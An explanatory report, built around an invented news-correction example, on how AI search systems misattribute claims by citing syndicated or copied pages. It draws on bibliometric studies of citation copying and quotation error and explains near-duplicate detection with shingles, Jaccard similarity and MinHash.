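# How AI search systems propagate provenance errors through syndicated and copied sources

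## What is a provenance error, and how does an AI search system come to cite a page?

In an AI search system, a language model retrieves web pages and writes an answer that cites them. Examples include Google's AI Overviews and AI Mode, ChatGPT's search feature, Perplexity and Microsoft's Copilot. The provenance of a claim is where it came from, including the steps by which it reached the reader. A citation implies that the answer's content came from the linked page. A provenance error is a false statement or implication about where a claim came from, and it can occur even when the claim is true. Much of the web repeats text that first appeared elsewhere, so a system can find a page with the right words and still mislead the reader about their origin.

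This report uses an invented example throughout. On Monday morning, a news agency reports that the closure of a car plant will eliminate 4,000 jobs. The company's statement gave the figure as 400. Within an hour, ten outlets reprint the story, including a regional newspaper, the Gazette. At noon, the agency corrects its own page. Four of the ten outlets update their reprints, but the Gazette and five others do not. On Tuesday, someone asks an AI search system how many jobs the closure will eliminate, and the system answers "4,000" with a link to the Gazette.

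The agency made a factual error when it printed the wrong number. The link adds a separate provenance error by presenting the Gazette as the source of a figure that its staff never gathered, with no sign that the agency has withdrawn it. If the agency had printed 400 from the start, the answer would have been correct, but the link would still have falsely implied that the Gazette was the source.

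### Originals and copies

The agency's page is the original, meaning the first publication of a text or finding by the body that reported or produced it. The ten reprints are copies, meaning later publications that repeat an earlier one verbatim, with edits or as a rewrite.

Most copying of news is legitimate. News agencies sell text, called agency copy, to outlets that subscribe. Syndication is the broader practice of republishing text under licence, as when Yahoo News carries an article from USA Today. Other sites republish articles without permission. A licence can require an outlet to pass on corrections, while a site that copied the text without permission has no such arrangement with the publisher, even though the text on the two pages may be identical.

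AI search systems have cited both syndicated copies and unofficial republications of news articles. Tow Center's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem* tested eight systems in February 2025 by giving them excerpts from news articles and asking for the source. Although the Texas Tribune had a partnership with Perplexity, in ten queries about Tribune articles the paid version, Perplexity Pro, cited syndicated copies three times, and the free version cited an unofficial republication once.

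Copies can also be copied. If a blogger rewrites the Gazette's reprint, then the agency's page, the Gazette's page and the blog post form a copy chain, a group of publications linked by copying. Their lineage is the order of copying, from agency to Gazette to blog. Someone with only the three texts can often recognise the chain without being able to work out the lineage.

### From web page to citation

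**Crawling.** A crawler is a program that follows links and fetches the pages it finds. Site owners tell crawlers what they may fetch in a file named robots.txt at the top level of the site. *Robots Exclusion Protocol* (Koster, 2022) sets out the current standard. Each group of rules names one or more crawlers and lists the paths they may or may not visit. If two rules match the same address, the more specific one applies. Compliance is up to the crawler's operator, since the rules are "not a form of access authorization". A company may run several crawlers under different names. OpenAI uses OAI-SearchBot for ChatGPT's search results and GPTBot for training data. A third, ChatGPT-User, visits pages in response to a user's request, and OpenAI warns that robots.txt rules may not apply to it.

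A robots.txt file applies only to its own site, not to copies elsewhere. Suppose the agency bars OAI-SearchBot and the Gazette admits it. The system still gets the agency's story from the Gazette, but it can't read the agency's own page, which has the correction. The Tow Center recorded a real case in which USA Today blocked ChatGPT's crawler and ChatGPT instead cited a version of a USA Today article on Yahoo News.

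A British rule for Google now bears on this gap. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) issued its *Notice under section 19(1) of the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act* on 3 June 2026, and it took effect six months later. The notice lets publishers withhold their content from Google's generative AI and forbids Google to get around that choice by acquiring the content through other sources. The CMA's accompanying decision, *Publisher Conduct Requirement* (2026), gives the example of paying a third party to crawl the site. The notice does not mention reprints, and its definition of a publisher covers anyone who makes content available on the web, including the Gazette. It is therefore unclear whether the rule applies to a licensed reprint on a site that has not opted out.

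During indexing, the search engine stores the pages its crawler fetched and sorts out the duplicates. According to Google's *What is canonicalization*, Google identifies the main content of each page, groups pages whose main content is the same or very similar, and picks one, the canonical page, to represent the group. The signals it lists are technical: whether the page uses a secure connection, redirects, the site's own list of its pages, and a tag with which a publisher can name its preferred address, which Google treats as a hint. First publication is not on the list. Google says it aims to choose the most complete and useful page, which may well be a reprint. In rare situations, according to Google's *Fix canonicalization issues*, the algorithm selects a page on a site that took the content without permission.

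This choice affects how soon Google picks up a correction. Google revisits the canonical page most regularly and the duplicates less often, so if the Gazette's reprint represents the group, Google may take longer to revisit the agency's corrected page. Bing's *Does Duplicate Content Hurt SEO and AI Search Visibility?* warns that AI answers can have a similar problem, because language models group near-duplicate addresses and may choose an outdated version to represent the set. Two reprints of the plant story that differ in a single number would very likely count as near-duplicates.

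The two companies also give publishers conflicting advice. Bing recommends that syndication partners add a tag pointing to the original, where their agreements allow it. Google advises against relying on the tag for syndicated articles, because the two pages are often very different, and recommends that partners block indexing of the reprint. An agency with ten licensees would have to persuade all ten to block indexing, and a partner that wants search traffic has a reason to refuse.

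An AI search system seldom searches for only the user's exact question. Google describes query fan-out, in which the model generates several related queries and runs them at the same time. For a question about fixing a lawn full of weeds, these might include one about herbicides and another about prevention. Rewriting a question can sometimes remove information about origin. If a user asks "What did the agency report about jobs at the plant?", a query that keeps only the plant and the jobs no longer specifies the agency as the source. Running several queries can also return several reprints of one story as separate results.

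Google's AI features rely on its core ranking systems to retrieve relevant pages from the index. According to Bing, publishing the same content at several addresses divides clicks, links and other signals of a page's standing among them. An original whose readers are spread across ten reprints can therefore rank below a reprint on a busier site. As a rough baseline, a system that chose at random among the eleven pages in the example would pick a copy ten times in eleven and a page with the withdrawn figure six times in eleven.

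Search engines have some evidence of origin at this stage. Google announced in *New ways to find your favorite sources and original content* that more article links on its results page would carry a "Highly Cited" badge, which marks articles that many other stories have cited and is meant to lead people to the primary reporting. Google did not say there whether the same signal affects which pages are used in an AI answer. Citation counts are also an imperfect guide to origin, since a rewrite in a famous newspaper can attract more citations than the local report it was based on.

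**Choice of passages.** A system may give the model only part of a page. Schreieder, Schopf and Färber (2025), in *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation*, surveyed 134 papers on generating text with evidence and found that 43 percent cited whole documents and 40 percent cited paragraphs, while far fewer cited smaller units. A reprint usually credits the agency in the byline or at the foot of the page, and correction notices tend to appear in the same places. If the model receives only the paragraph with the job figure, which contains neither, the Gazette's web address may be its only clue to where the text came from.

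In the generation step, the model writes an answer with the chosen passages in its input, a method called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). Schreieder and colleagues point out that standard RAG does not provide attribution by itself, so designers have to add a mechanism that refers back to the retrieved documents. The model may also combine the passages with its parametric memory, meaning what it knows from training. If a sentence merges three passages with a remembered fact, nothing in the sentence shows which part came from which source.

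Schreieder and colleagues found that the most common design, used in 58 percent of approaches that draw on external evidence, is to retrieve documents first and use them to generate the answer. Another 18 percent write the answer first and then look for pages that support it. Commercial products may not follow either design strictly. Google's *AI features and your website*, an earlier guide for site owners, described its models as identifying supporting pages while they generate the response. Google's later *Attribution and Factuality in Search Generative AI Features* explains more fully how Google chooses links, checks their accuracy and handles misattributed content. Schwartz (2026) reported it as new on 24 November 2026 in *Google Explains How Links Are Selected & Shown In AI Overviews*.

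### Four kinds of provenance error

The simplest kind is a citation to the wrong page. The system answers "4,000" and links to a Gazette article about a different factory, or to an address that does not exist. A reader who clicks the link will find nothing about the claim. In the field's terms, the citation lacks support because the cited page neither states nor entails the claim.

A system can also cite a copy in place of the original, as in the example when it links to the Gazette and leaves out the agency. The error is the implication that the Gazette did the reporting. "The agency reported 4,000 job losses, in a story that the Gazette carried" would be accurate about provenance, although still wrong about the jobs. The CMA's notice requires Google to take reasonable steps to attribute publishers' content clearly and accurately, but does not settle whether a bare link to a licensed reprint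 meets that standard.

Sometimes the answer did not come from the cited page. The model might take the figure from a radio station's reprint, or from parametric memory, and the system might then attach the Gazette's page because its text matches. A citation is faithful if the page supports the claim and also influenced the model to make it. In this example, the Gazette's page supports the claim but did not influence the model. Influence is hard to establish, even for the companies that run these products. The CMA's draft guidance referred to content that makes a "significant contribution" to a response. Google objected that this was inherently difficult to determine, and the regulator dropped the term, citing its ambiguity and the technical challenges. Outsiders have to rely on experiments, such as removing a page and asking the question again.

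The remaining kind of error is counting copies of one report as independent reports, meaning reports based on separately gathered information. The system writes that "several outlets report 4,000 job losses" and links to the Gazette and two other uncorrected reprints, but all three carry the same agency report. Google's *Find information in faster & easier ways with AI Overviews* advises users to check important information in more than one place. A reader who follows that advice can go from the Gazette to five other sites, find 4,000 on every one, and become more confident in a withdrawn figure.

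Checking for support will catch the link to an unrelated article or a dead address. It cannot rule out the other errors, because a support test has only two inputs, the claim and the text of the cited page:

- The agency's first version and the Gazette's verbatim reprint have the same text, so the test must return the same verdict for both. Which came first is a fact about their history.
- Whether the Gazette's page influenced the model is a fact about how the system produced the answer. The page would support the claim equally well if the system had never retrieved it.
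- Three reprints each pass the test separately. Their dependence on one another is a relation between pages, and a test that examines one page at a time has no access to it.

After a correction, a support test can favour an uncorrected copy over the corrected original. The agency's page now gives 400, so it fails as support for "4,000", while the Gazette's outdated reprint passes. A system that drafted the wrong figure and then searched for a supporting page would therefore reject the agency's page and select the reprint. A support test does not measure provenance faithfulness, which is the degree to which an answer truthfully shows which pages it drew on, where their content originated and how many independent reports support it.

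### When a copy is the right page to cite

Linking to a copy is sometimes reasonable. If the original is behind a paywall, a licensed reprint that anyone can open lets more readers check the claim. The system may also be unable to use the original. An answer on Microsoft's question-and-answer site states that Bing-powered features, including Copilot when it draws on web pages, can use only publicly accessible pages that have no login or paywall. This is thin evidence about one company's products, but the same limit plausibly applies to any system that depends on a public index. A news agency may also send a story to subscribers without posting it on a public site, in which case a subscriber's page is the closest a reader can get to the original.

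Other copies are preferable because they add something. A translation helps readers who cannot understand the original, and an edited version may include local detail that the agency left out. If the Gazette's reporter had called the plant and confirmed a number, the Gazette would be the original source for that part of the article and a copy for the rest.

A link to a reprint does little harm when the reprint matches the current version of the original and the answer names the agency. Citing an unauthorised copy is harder to defend, even when its text is accurate, because the original publisher loses both the attribution and the potential traffic, as the Tow Center observed of copies generally. The Gazette's page is too out of date to show how many jobs will be cut. But it is better evidence of what the agency first published on Monday morning than the agency's own page, which no longer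 shows the original figure.

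## How do errors spread when scholars copy citations?

Scholars copied one another's references long before AI search systems existed. The copying is hard to detect because an accurate copy looks the same as a reference that the author took from the original. Researchers in bibliometrics, the statistical study of publications and citations, detected it by looking for repeated mistakes. If one author mistypes a page number and later authors give the same wrong number, the later authors probably copied it.

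### What misprints reveal about copying

In *Read before you cite!*, Simkin and Roychowdhury used misprints in citations to estimate how many citing authors had read the work they cited. Their main case was a 1973 physics paper by Kosterlitz and Thouless, which had about 4,300 citations by late 2002. According to the Institute for Scientific Information's citation database, 196 of those citations contained a misprint. There were only 45 different misprints, and one wrong page number appeared 78 times.

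Simkin and Roychowdhury treated a repeated misprint as a sign of copying. A four-digit page number can be misprinted in about 10,000 ways, and if all were equally likely, two authors would almost never make the same mistake by chance.

Let D be the number of distinct misprints and T the total number of misprinted citations. Somebody made each of the 45 misprints first, and the other 151 citations repeated one. Suppose that everyone who introduced a misprint had read the original paper, and that everyone who repeated one had not. The share of readers, R, is then:

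R ≈ D / T = 45 / 196 ≈ 0.23

The supposition about those who introduced misprints is doubtful, because a person who copies a reference can mistype it too. In *An introduction to the theory of citing*, Simkin and Roychowdhury showed that the formula holds without it. Think of each misprint as the start of a family, made up of the reference that introduced it and all the references that descend from it through copying. The average family has one founder and 151 / 45 ≈ 3.4 copies. People who copy a reference don't know whether it contains a misprint, so they should copy correct references just as often. Each reference taken from the original paper would then also have about 3.4 copies, which means that about one reference in 4.4 came from the original:

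R ≈ 1 / (1 + 3.4) ≈ 0.23

Copiers also introduce new misprints, which take a reference out of its family and make the family look too small. With N for the total number of citations, the corrected formula is:

R = (D / T) × (N − T) / (N − D) = (45 / 196) × (4,104 / 4,255) ≈ 0.22

This version assumes that the proportion of misprinted citations has reached a steady level, but the chain began with a correct reference and misprints took time to accumulate. When Simkin and Roychowdhury allowed for that, the estimate fell to 0.17.

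Simkin and Roychowdhury later applied the model to twelve high-profile papers in *Stochastic modeling of citation slips*. Their simulations gave estimates from 10 to 49 percent for the share of citers who had read the paper they cited. If the true share was the same for all twelve papers, the median estimate was 18 percent, with a 95 percent probability that the share was below 34 percent. Authors are more likely to find a little-cited paper directly than through someone else's reference list, so the model implies that a larger share of citers read less famous papers. For the scientific literature in general, they put the share at about 33 percent.

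### What survives of the 20 percent estimate

The model detects where authors got a reference and uses this as evidence of whether they read the work, but this evidence can mislead in both directions. An author who read the paper in a library and later copied the reference from a colleague's list counts as a non-reader. An author who took the reference from a reliable database and never opened the paper counts as a reader, because Simkin and Roychowdhury defined a reader as anyone who at least consulted the original or another trusted source. Misprint counts can't show which error is more common.

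Simkin and Roychowdhury replied that, before the internet, copying a reference saved almost no effort for someone who had the original at hand, and that anyone who used a misprinted reference to find the paper would probably have noticed the mistake. Both points are plausible, but scholars could still have read a paper first and copied its reference later. In *Theory of citing*, Simkin and Roychowdhury (2011) conceded that the step from copying to not reading "cannot be rigorously proved" and defended it as the simplest explanation. Their main claim there was that authors copy about 70 to 90 percent of scientific citations from other reference lists. Misprints are better evidence of copying than of not reading.

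A physicist who had studied citation statistics thought the estimate might be too low and put the share of readers at 50 percent, according to the US Office of Research Integrity's *How Many Cited Papers are Not Read by Citing Authors?* (2003). The office gave no calculation for his figure, so it is evidence of expert disagreement but not a rival measurement. Klitzing, Hoekstra and Strijbos asked authors directly and found in 2018 that more than three quarters admitted to having read only parts of papers they cited, according to Mindwise's *Citing is Easy, Reading is Hard*. Partial reading falls between the model's two categories.

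Another objection is that the database itself introduced some of the misprints. Stegmann (2002), in a mailing-list post also titled *Read before you cite!*, looked up five of the papers that the database listed with the most common misprint, page 118 instead of 1181. Three of the five had printed the reference correctly. Simkin and Roychowdhury then checked 88 supposedly misprinted citations against the original articles and found that 16, or 18 percent, were correct. They considered this error rate tolerable.

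Database errors can be much more common than that. Specht (2010), in *Citation mutation, revisited*, examined wrong versions of a reference to a 1970 *Nature* article by Laemmli that starts on page 680. He found that identical misprints can have quite different origins:

- Page 777 appeared in a few articles on closely related topics that also cited one another, which points to copying.
- Page 681 appeared across unrelated fields, which suggests that many authors had made the same typing error independently.
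- Page 685 went from fewer than five cases a year in the early 1990s to about 600 a year. Most of the listed articles did not contain the error, so the database had created it.

Some authors also repeat their own misprints, which is not evidence that they copied from other authors. In the Kosterlitz and Thouless case, Simkin and Roychowdhury found 39 repeats in papers that shared an author. Without these repeats, T falls from 196 to 157 and D / T rises from 23 to 29 percent.

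Combining the two corrections gives a rough estimate. If 18 percent of the remaining 157 misprints were database errors, and all of those were repeats, about 128 genuine misprints would be left and D / T would be about 35 percent, so roughly two thirds of the references would still be copies. Independent typing errors could raise the share of originals further, but they are unlikely to explain the most common misprint. Simkin and Roychowdhury calculated that even if one in fifty misprints independently took that form, it should have appeared about four times, but it appeared 78 times in the database.

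Shared errors in titles are another sign of copying. Simkin and Roychowdhury describe an earlier study by Broadus of 148 papers that cited both a well-known book and a work whose title the book had misquoted. Of these, 34 (23 percent) contained the same misquotation. Mindwise describes a more recent case in which an editorial by Pashler and Wagenmakers gave the wrong title for a famous 1979 paper by Rosenthal, and 21 later papers contained the same error.

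The estimate is therefore more reliable about copying than about reading. A large share of authors who cited famous papers, and probably most, copied the reference from someone else's list. The evidence does not establish that only 20 percent of citing authors had read the work.

### Errors about the content of a source

A misprint is an error in the details readers use to find a source, while a quotation error cites a real work for something it doesn't say. In the car plant example, a blogger who gives the wrong date for the agency's story has made a misprint, and one who writes that the agency reported 4,000 new jobs has made a quotation error. Either error can occur without the other, so misprint rates can't be used to estimate how often authors misrepresent their sources.

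Medicine has the best data on quotation errors, because researchers there have repeatedly checked claims against the works cited for them. Jergas and Baethge (2015), in *Quotation accuracy in medical journal articles*, combined 28 such studies. Baethge and Jergas (2025), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine*, added 18 newer ones.

| | 2015 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
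| Studies | 28 | 46 |
| Sample | 7,321 references | 32,074 quotations |
| All errors | 25.4% | 16.9% |
| Major errors | 11.9% | 8.0% |
| Minor errors | 11.5% | 7.8% |
| Change over time | None detected | None detected |

An error is major if the source does not support the claim at all. In one example, authors stated that immediate memory remains intact in Korsakoff's syndrome, a memory disorder, but cited sources that did not mention the syndrome. An error is minor if the main point still holds. One author, for instance, wrote of "42 patients" where the source described 42 abscesses in 40 patients.

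The fall from 25.4 to 16.9 percent comes from a change in counting. The earlier analysis mostly divided the number of errors by the number of references, while the later one divided it by the number of quotations, meaning the places in the text where authors cite a source. If an article cites one study three times and misrepresents it once, that is one error in one reference but one error in three quotations. When Baethge and Jergas recalculated the original 28 studies the new way, they got 17.0 percent, almost the same as for the full set. Their analysis of errors by year also showed no improvement since the 1980s.

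Error rates vary widely around these averages. Baethge and Jergas calculated that a new study of the same kind could plausibly find a rate anywhere from 5 to 46 percent. They had to estimate the number of quotations for 22 of the 46 studies, and the error rate in those studies was 12.7 percent, compared with 21.5 percent in the rest, so the true average may be higher than 16.9 percent. Figures for major errors are probably more reliable than those for minor ones, because the only study in the 2015 analysis that reported agreement between raters separately for major and minor errors found low agreement on minor ones.

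These meta-analyses measure how common quotation errors are, but they don't show whether authors make them independently or copy them. Studies that follow a single source can help show which. *Theory of citing* and its predecessors deal with strings of digits, but Simkin and Roychowdhury also describe a study by Hoerman and Nowicke of errors in quoted words. Two sociologists, Cole and Cole, had introduced three distortions when quoting a passage from the philosopher Ortega. Hoerman and Nowicke found seven later papers that cited Cole and Cole and quoted the same passage, and six had all three distortions.

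*Case study in major quotation errors* provides stronger evidence that authors cite works without reading them. It examines citations of a commentary that criticised the Newcastle–Ottawa Scale, a checklist for judging the quality of medical studies. In a random sample of 100 papers that cited the commentary, 96 were systematic reviews, and all but two of those presented it as support for using the scale. Scholars who copy a paper's page number from elsewhere may still have read the paper, but those who had read this commentary would be unlikely to take it for an endorsement. The result can't be generalised to other works, because researchers tend to choose a work for this kind of study after noticing that people misquote it. Baethge and Jergas left single-source studies out of their averages for this reason.

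Quotation errors are also a problem for AI search systems that draw on scholarly articles. If a medical article misstates a trial's result, a system may repeat the error and link to the article. The citation then passes a support test because the article supports the answer, even though the answer is wrong. Baethge and Jergas warn that AI may pass on existing quotation errors in this way, but note that it may also help detect them.

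### How citations gave authority to a claim about beta amyloid

Selective citation can make a whole field's evidence look stronger than it is, even where most of the references are accurate. Greenberg (2009), in *How citation distortions create unfounded authority*, traced how this happened with one claim about inclusion body myositis, a muscle disease. The claim was that beta amyloid, a protein known for its role in Alzheimer's disease, is abnormally present in patients' muscle fibres and damages them.

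Greenberg, a neurologist at Harvard Medical School, searched the medical database PubMed for every English-language paper that addressed the claim. He found 242 and extracted each relevant statement and its supporting citations. He then built a network with papers as points and citations as links, and classified each link as supportive, neutral or critical. A second investigator checked the extraction for 17 percent of the papers, including all that had experimental data on the claim.

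The network had 675 citations, of which 636 were supportive and 21 critical. Greenberg also counted citation paths, the chains that lead from one paper through others to an earlier one, and found 220,553 that supported the claim. The number is so large because paths multiply. If 20 papers cite a review and the review cites five experiments, the network gains 100 two-step paths without any new experiment. Path counts show how widely a claim has spread, not how much evidence supports it.

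To find the papers with the most authority, Greenberg used an algorithm of the kind that search engines use to rank web pages. It scores a paper by the pattern of citations it receives, regardless of the quality of its data. All of the top ten papers endorsed the claim, but only four contained experimental data about it. All four came from the same laboratory, and two probably reported mostly the same data, so the apparent broad agreement rested largely on one group's experiments.

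**Selective citing.** Six other papers contained data that weakened or contradicted the claim. Three of them, from independent laboratories, covered 35 patients in total. The researchers found no affected muscle fibres in 28 of the patients and five or fewer in the other seven, although a typical biopsy section contains thousands of fibres. Of the 214 citations to experimental data on the claim, 94 percent went to the four supportive papers and 6 percent to the six critical ones. Two of the critical papers came from the same laboratory as the four supportive ones, so prejudice against particular researchers does not explain the difference.

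Many authors cited review articles, which summarise earlier work, instead of the original experiments. A single review lay on 63 percent of all citation paths, compared with about 2 percent for a randomly selected paper. Four reviews by one research group lay on 95 percent. These reviews directed readers to the supportive experiments, and no review mentioned the critical data, so an author who relied on them would have had little chance of learning about the contrary results. Between 1996 and 2007, the number of supportive citations grew sevenfold and the number of supportive paths grew 777-fold.

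Some authors cited critical data but changed its meaning. One laboratory had found no beta amyloid or related protein in three of five patients, and only a few affected fibres in the other two. Three later papers presented this as confirmation of the claim, and over the next ten years those three citations led to 7,848 supportive citation paths. In another case, authors had suggested that certain deposits "may represent early changes" in the disease, and a later paper cited them when stating as fact that the deposits come before other damage. Greenberg found 37 citations for the idea that beta amyloid accumulates early, nine of which were to papers with no statement on timing.

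Greenberg also ran a simulation in which every author who had made a supportive claim also cited the critical papers of equivalent content then available. Five of the six neglected papers then reached authority status, which shows that missing citations were enough to explain their obscurity. The simulation is weaker evidence of what fair citation would have looked like, because it assumed that the critical papers deserved equal recognition. Some authors may have judged them weaker, although Greenberg found serious technical weaknesses in the supportive papers too.

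The study covers one claim, and Greenberg ran no experiments to test it. Other readers might classify some of the statements differently. The study is useful because it separates the number of citations for a claim from the number of independent findings behind it. Counting papers would have shown overwhelming agreement, but tracing the citations back to experiments would have turned up four papers on one side and six on the other.

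### The spinach legend

Citations in Greenberg's network usually led back to real experiments, but citations can also lead back to nothing. According to a well-known story, scientists in the 1890s misplaced a decimal point when measuring the iron in spinach, which made the figure ten times too high. German researchers are supposed to have discovered the mistake in the 1930s, too late to change the popular belief that spinach is unusually rich in iron. Scholars have often retold this story as a warning about careless science.

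Ole Bjørn Rekdal followed the references in his 2014 article "Academic urban legends". According to The Scholarly Kitchen (2014), a blog about academic publishing, he found neither a study from the 1890s with a decimal error nor a study from the 1930s that corrected one. The names of the German scientists also varied from one telling to the next.

Many authors had relied on a 1981 article in the *British Medical Journal* by Terry Hamblin. According to passages from Rekdal's article reproduced in the online post *academic urban legends about spinach and iron*, Hamblin gave no reference for the decimal error and did not say who had made it or who had found it. Later authors still repeated the story in journals and books. A citation to Hamblin looked like evidence even though his account had no identifiable source.

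The criminologist Mike Sutton, whose research Rekdal drew on, found a version of the story that predates Hamblin's, by the nutrition scientist Arnold Bender. *The Dysology Hypothesis* (2010) quotes Bender as writing that a Professor Schupan repeated the analysis in 1937 and found a tenth of the iron previously reported. Bender said only that the fame of spinach "appears to have been based on" a misplaced decimal point. Later tellings presented this guess as fact, much as happened with the hypothesis about early deposits in Greenberg's network.

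Sutton proposed other explanations for the high figures, such as contamination during the analysis or confusion between fresh and dried spinach, which contains far more iron by weight because it has lost its water. A real decimal error may still lie behind the legend. *The wrong old narrative* identifies one in a 1939 article in *Science*, but it concerned dried peas and beans, and the paper suggests that Bender confused these with spinach from memory. That would explain the story, though there is no direct evidence that it happened.

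Authors who rely on an intermediary can cite it or conceal it. Those who cited Hamblin for the decimal error at least showed readers where they found the story. In the medical literature, Baethge and Jergas call the open form a secondary quotation, as when an author cites a review for a result that comes from an experiment. It made up 5.3 percent of quotations in the 18 studies that measured it. Many researchers count it as an error because it credits the wrong people and doesn't take readers to the original claim. *Detecting Invisible Triangular Citations in Biomedical Research Using a Dual-Threshold Framework* calls the concealed form an invisible triangular citation. An author learns about a work from an intermediary, then cites only the original. The reference looks better than a secondary quotation, but it hides the intermediary, where an error could have entered.

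### Four patterns to test in AI search systems

These studies suggest four patterns to look for in AI search systems, though the resemblance may be only partial. Copying a reference saves a scholar hours of reading, but an AI system can process a page in seconds. It may fail for different reasons, such as a crawler that can't reach the original.

An AI system can cite a page for a claim it got elsewhere, as when it links to the Gazette for a figure from parametric memory. The link would resemble an invisible triangular citation, in which the cited source contains the claim but the writer got it from another source. Experimenters can test for this more directly than bibliometricians can test for unread references, because they can ask the system the same question again without the Gazette's page, while bibliometricians cannot rerun a scholar's writing.

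**Citing an intermediary.** Here the system uses the Gazette's page but presents it as the source of the agency's report. Testing for this requires a set of stories whose originals are known and a record of which pages the system could reach. The record is needed because citing the Gazette when the agency's page was available is a different failure from citing it when the system could find only the Gazette.

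Greenberg's network shows how hundreds of citations can accumulate around a few experiments. A language model that reads six reprints of the agency's story may similarly treat them as six confirmations. An experimenter could test this by giving the model one report, then the same report with five reprints, then the same report with five independently researched ones. The independent reports should raise the model's confidence. If the reprints raise it as much, the model is treating copies as independent evidence.

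**Repeating an error after its correction.** Scholars go on citing papers after journals have retracted them, and an AI system may go on answering "4,000" after the agency has changed its page to 400. Greenberg's network is only indirect evidence of this, because the neglected papers contained contrary findings rather than corrections of the supportive ones. A direct test would record the system's answers before and after a dated correction and track uncorrected copies such as the Gazette's.

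## How can software tell a copy from its original?

Each of these tests depends on knowing which pages are copies, and nobody can sort millions of web pages by hand. Software that compares texts reliably finds near-verbatim reprints but is much worse at finding rewrites. It can seldom determine from the text alone which page came first.

### How common is copying in the news?

Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026), in *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, measured copying in CC-News, a public collection of news articles from the web. They took a random sample of 200,000 English-language articles that 6,877 outlets published between 2017 and 2019. Their detector linked 37,705 articles, or 18.9 percent, to a near-copy at another outlet. These articles formed 12,243 copy chains, of which 7,550 involved only two outlets and 165 involved between 11 and 50.

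To find out what lay behind the links, Metales and colleagues labelled 150 of the linked pairs:

| What connected the two articles | Pairs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Agency copy | 52 | 35% |
| Shared ownership | 40 | 27% |
| Syndication of non-agency content | 22 | 15% |
| Press release | 8 | 5% |
| Aggregator | 1 | 1% |
| Nothing (detector error) | 27 | 18% |

Agency copy accounts for 52 of the 123 genuine pairs, so a search for agency stories alone would miss more than half of the copying. The split is approximate because an AI assistant drafted the labels and some pairs fit two categories, as when newspapers with the same owner all carry the same agency story. Two of the authors then labelled 100 pairs without seeing the drafts. They always agreed on whether a pair was genuine copying, but chose the same label for only 84.

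The 18.9 percent is a lower bound, mainly because the sample contained only about 28 percent of the collection. If a sampled article had a single copy elsewhere in CC-News, the chance that the sample also contained that copy was only about 28 percent. If it had ten copies, the chance that the sample contained at least one of them was 96 percent. The sample therefore captures mass reprinting well but misses most isolated pairs. The detector also misses rewrites, which lowers the figure further.

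Rates of copying differ greatly between collections, so a rate from one language or period does not reliably predict the rate in another. *From Zero to Hero* (2026) describes a news-heavy Armenian collection of 5.82 million documents, from which software removed 22.4 percent as near-duplicates. The same procedure removed only 0.9 percent of a Russian collection from the same crawler. These percentages exclude the one document kept from each group of near-duplicates. The comparable figure for CC-News is 12.7 percent (37,705 − 12,243 articles out of 200,000), which counts only copies at other outlets.

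### From text to similarity score

The simplest detector looks for identical files, but it misses most near-duplicates. *Byte-Exact Deduplication in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) compared two methods on 13,197 messages people typed to a chatbot. Exact matching marked 5.8 percent as duplicates, and a method that tolerates small differences marked 31.3 percent.

Reprints of a news story differ because editors change the text. According to *Noise-Robust De-Duplication at Scale* (2022), the Associated Press historically edited stories it received from member newspapers, one of its roughly 100 local bureaus could edit them again, and local papers could then cut them to fit the page. A useful detector therefore has to measure partial overlap between articles.

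The standard method starts by dividing each text into shingles, which are runs of consecutive words. Metales and colleagues used runs of five. The phrase "the closure will eliminate 4,000 jobs" contains two such runs, "the closure will eliminate 4,000" and "closure will eliminate 4,000 jobs". Software usually removes punctuation and converts capitals to lowercase first, so that formatting doesn't affect the result.

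The next step is to compare the two sets of shingles. Jaccard similarity is the number of shingles that both texts contain, divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. In *On the resemblance and containment of documents*, Broder called this measure resemblance and applied it to more than 30 million web pages. Suppose the agency's story about the car plant and the Gazette's edited reprint have 100 distinct shingles each and share 80. Together they have 100 + 100 − 80 = 120, so:

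J = 80 / 120 ≈ 0.67

This is above the threshold of 0.6 that Metales and colleagues used, so their detector should link the two articles.

Correcting one number barely changes the score. Changing one word in the middle of the agency's story replaces five shingles, so the old and new versions share 95 of 105 distinct shingles, a similarity of 0.90. The agency's corrected page and the Gazette's outdated reprint would therefore still count as near-duplicates if they differed only in the job figure. This is useful for finding uncorrected copies, but it is a problem if a search engine keeps only one page from each group, because the score can't be used to tell which number is right.

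Cutting a story has a much larger effect. If the Gazette prints only the first half, all 50 of its shingles come from the agency's text, but the similarity is 50 / 100 = 0.5, which is below the threshold. Broder defined a second measure for such cases, containment, which is the share of one document's shingles that also appear in the other. Here the containment of the Gazette's article in the agency's is 50 / 50 = 1.

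### Comparing millions of pages

The number of pairs to compare grows roughly with the square of the number of documents. Leskovec (2025) calculates in a Stanford lecture that a million documents make about 500 billion pairs, which would take five days to check at a million comparisons a second. Detectors avoid most of this work by shortening the documents and skipping pairs that are unlikely to match.

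MinHash uses a hash function to assign each shingle a number that is effectively random but always the same for that shingle, then keeps only the smallest number from each document. In the example, each of the 120 shingles has the same chance of getting the smallest number overall. The two documents' minimums match if that shingle is one of the 80 they share and differ otherwise, so the probability of a match is 80 / 120, which is exactly the Jaccard similarity.

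One match or mismatch says little, so the software repeats the procedure with many hash functions and uses the share of matches as its estimate. Metales and colleagues used 64. The standard error of the estimate is:

√(J × (1 − J) / 64) = √(0.67 × 0.33 / 64) ≈ 0.06

For the Gazette's reprint, the estimate would usually fall between 0.61 and 0.73. About one time in seven it would be below 0.6, and a detector with a strict 0.6 threshold would miss the copy. Using 256 hash functions would halve the error. A verbatim reprint would not be missed this way because all its minimums match.

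Locality-sensitive hashing then selects the pairs worth comparing. The settings in *Mix, MinHash, and Match* (2025), a project that prepared training text for language models, show how it works. The software computes 112 minimums for each document and divides them into 14 bands of eight. Two documents become a candidate pair if all eight numbers match in at least one band. Since each number matches with probability J, the chance of becoming a candidate is 1 − (1 − J⁸)¹⁴:

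| Jaccard similarity | Chance of becoming a candidate pair |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 5% |
| 0.67 | 43% |
| 0.80 | 92% |
| 0.90 | more than 99.9% |

The software estimates the similarity of each candidate pair from the full set of minimums, links those at 0.8 or above, and joins linked pairs into clusters. These settings work for discarding near-identical text, but they would probably miss the Gazette's edited reprint. Finding edited copies requires smaller bands and a lower threshold, which also produce more false candidates.

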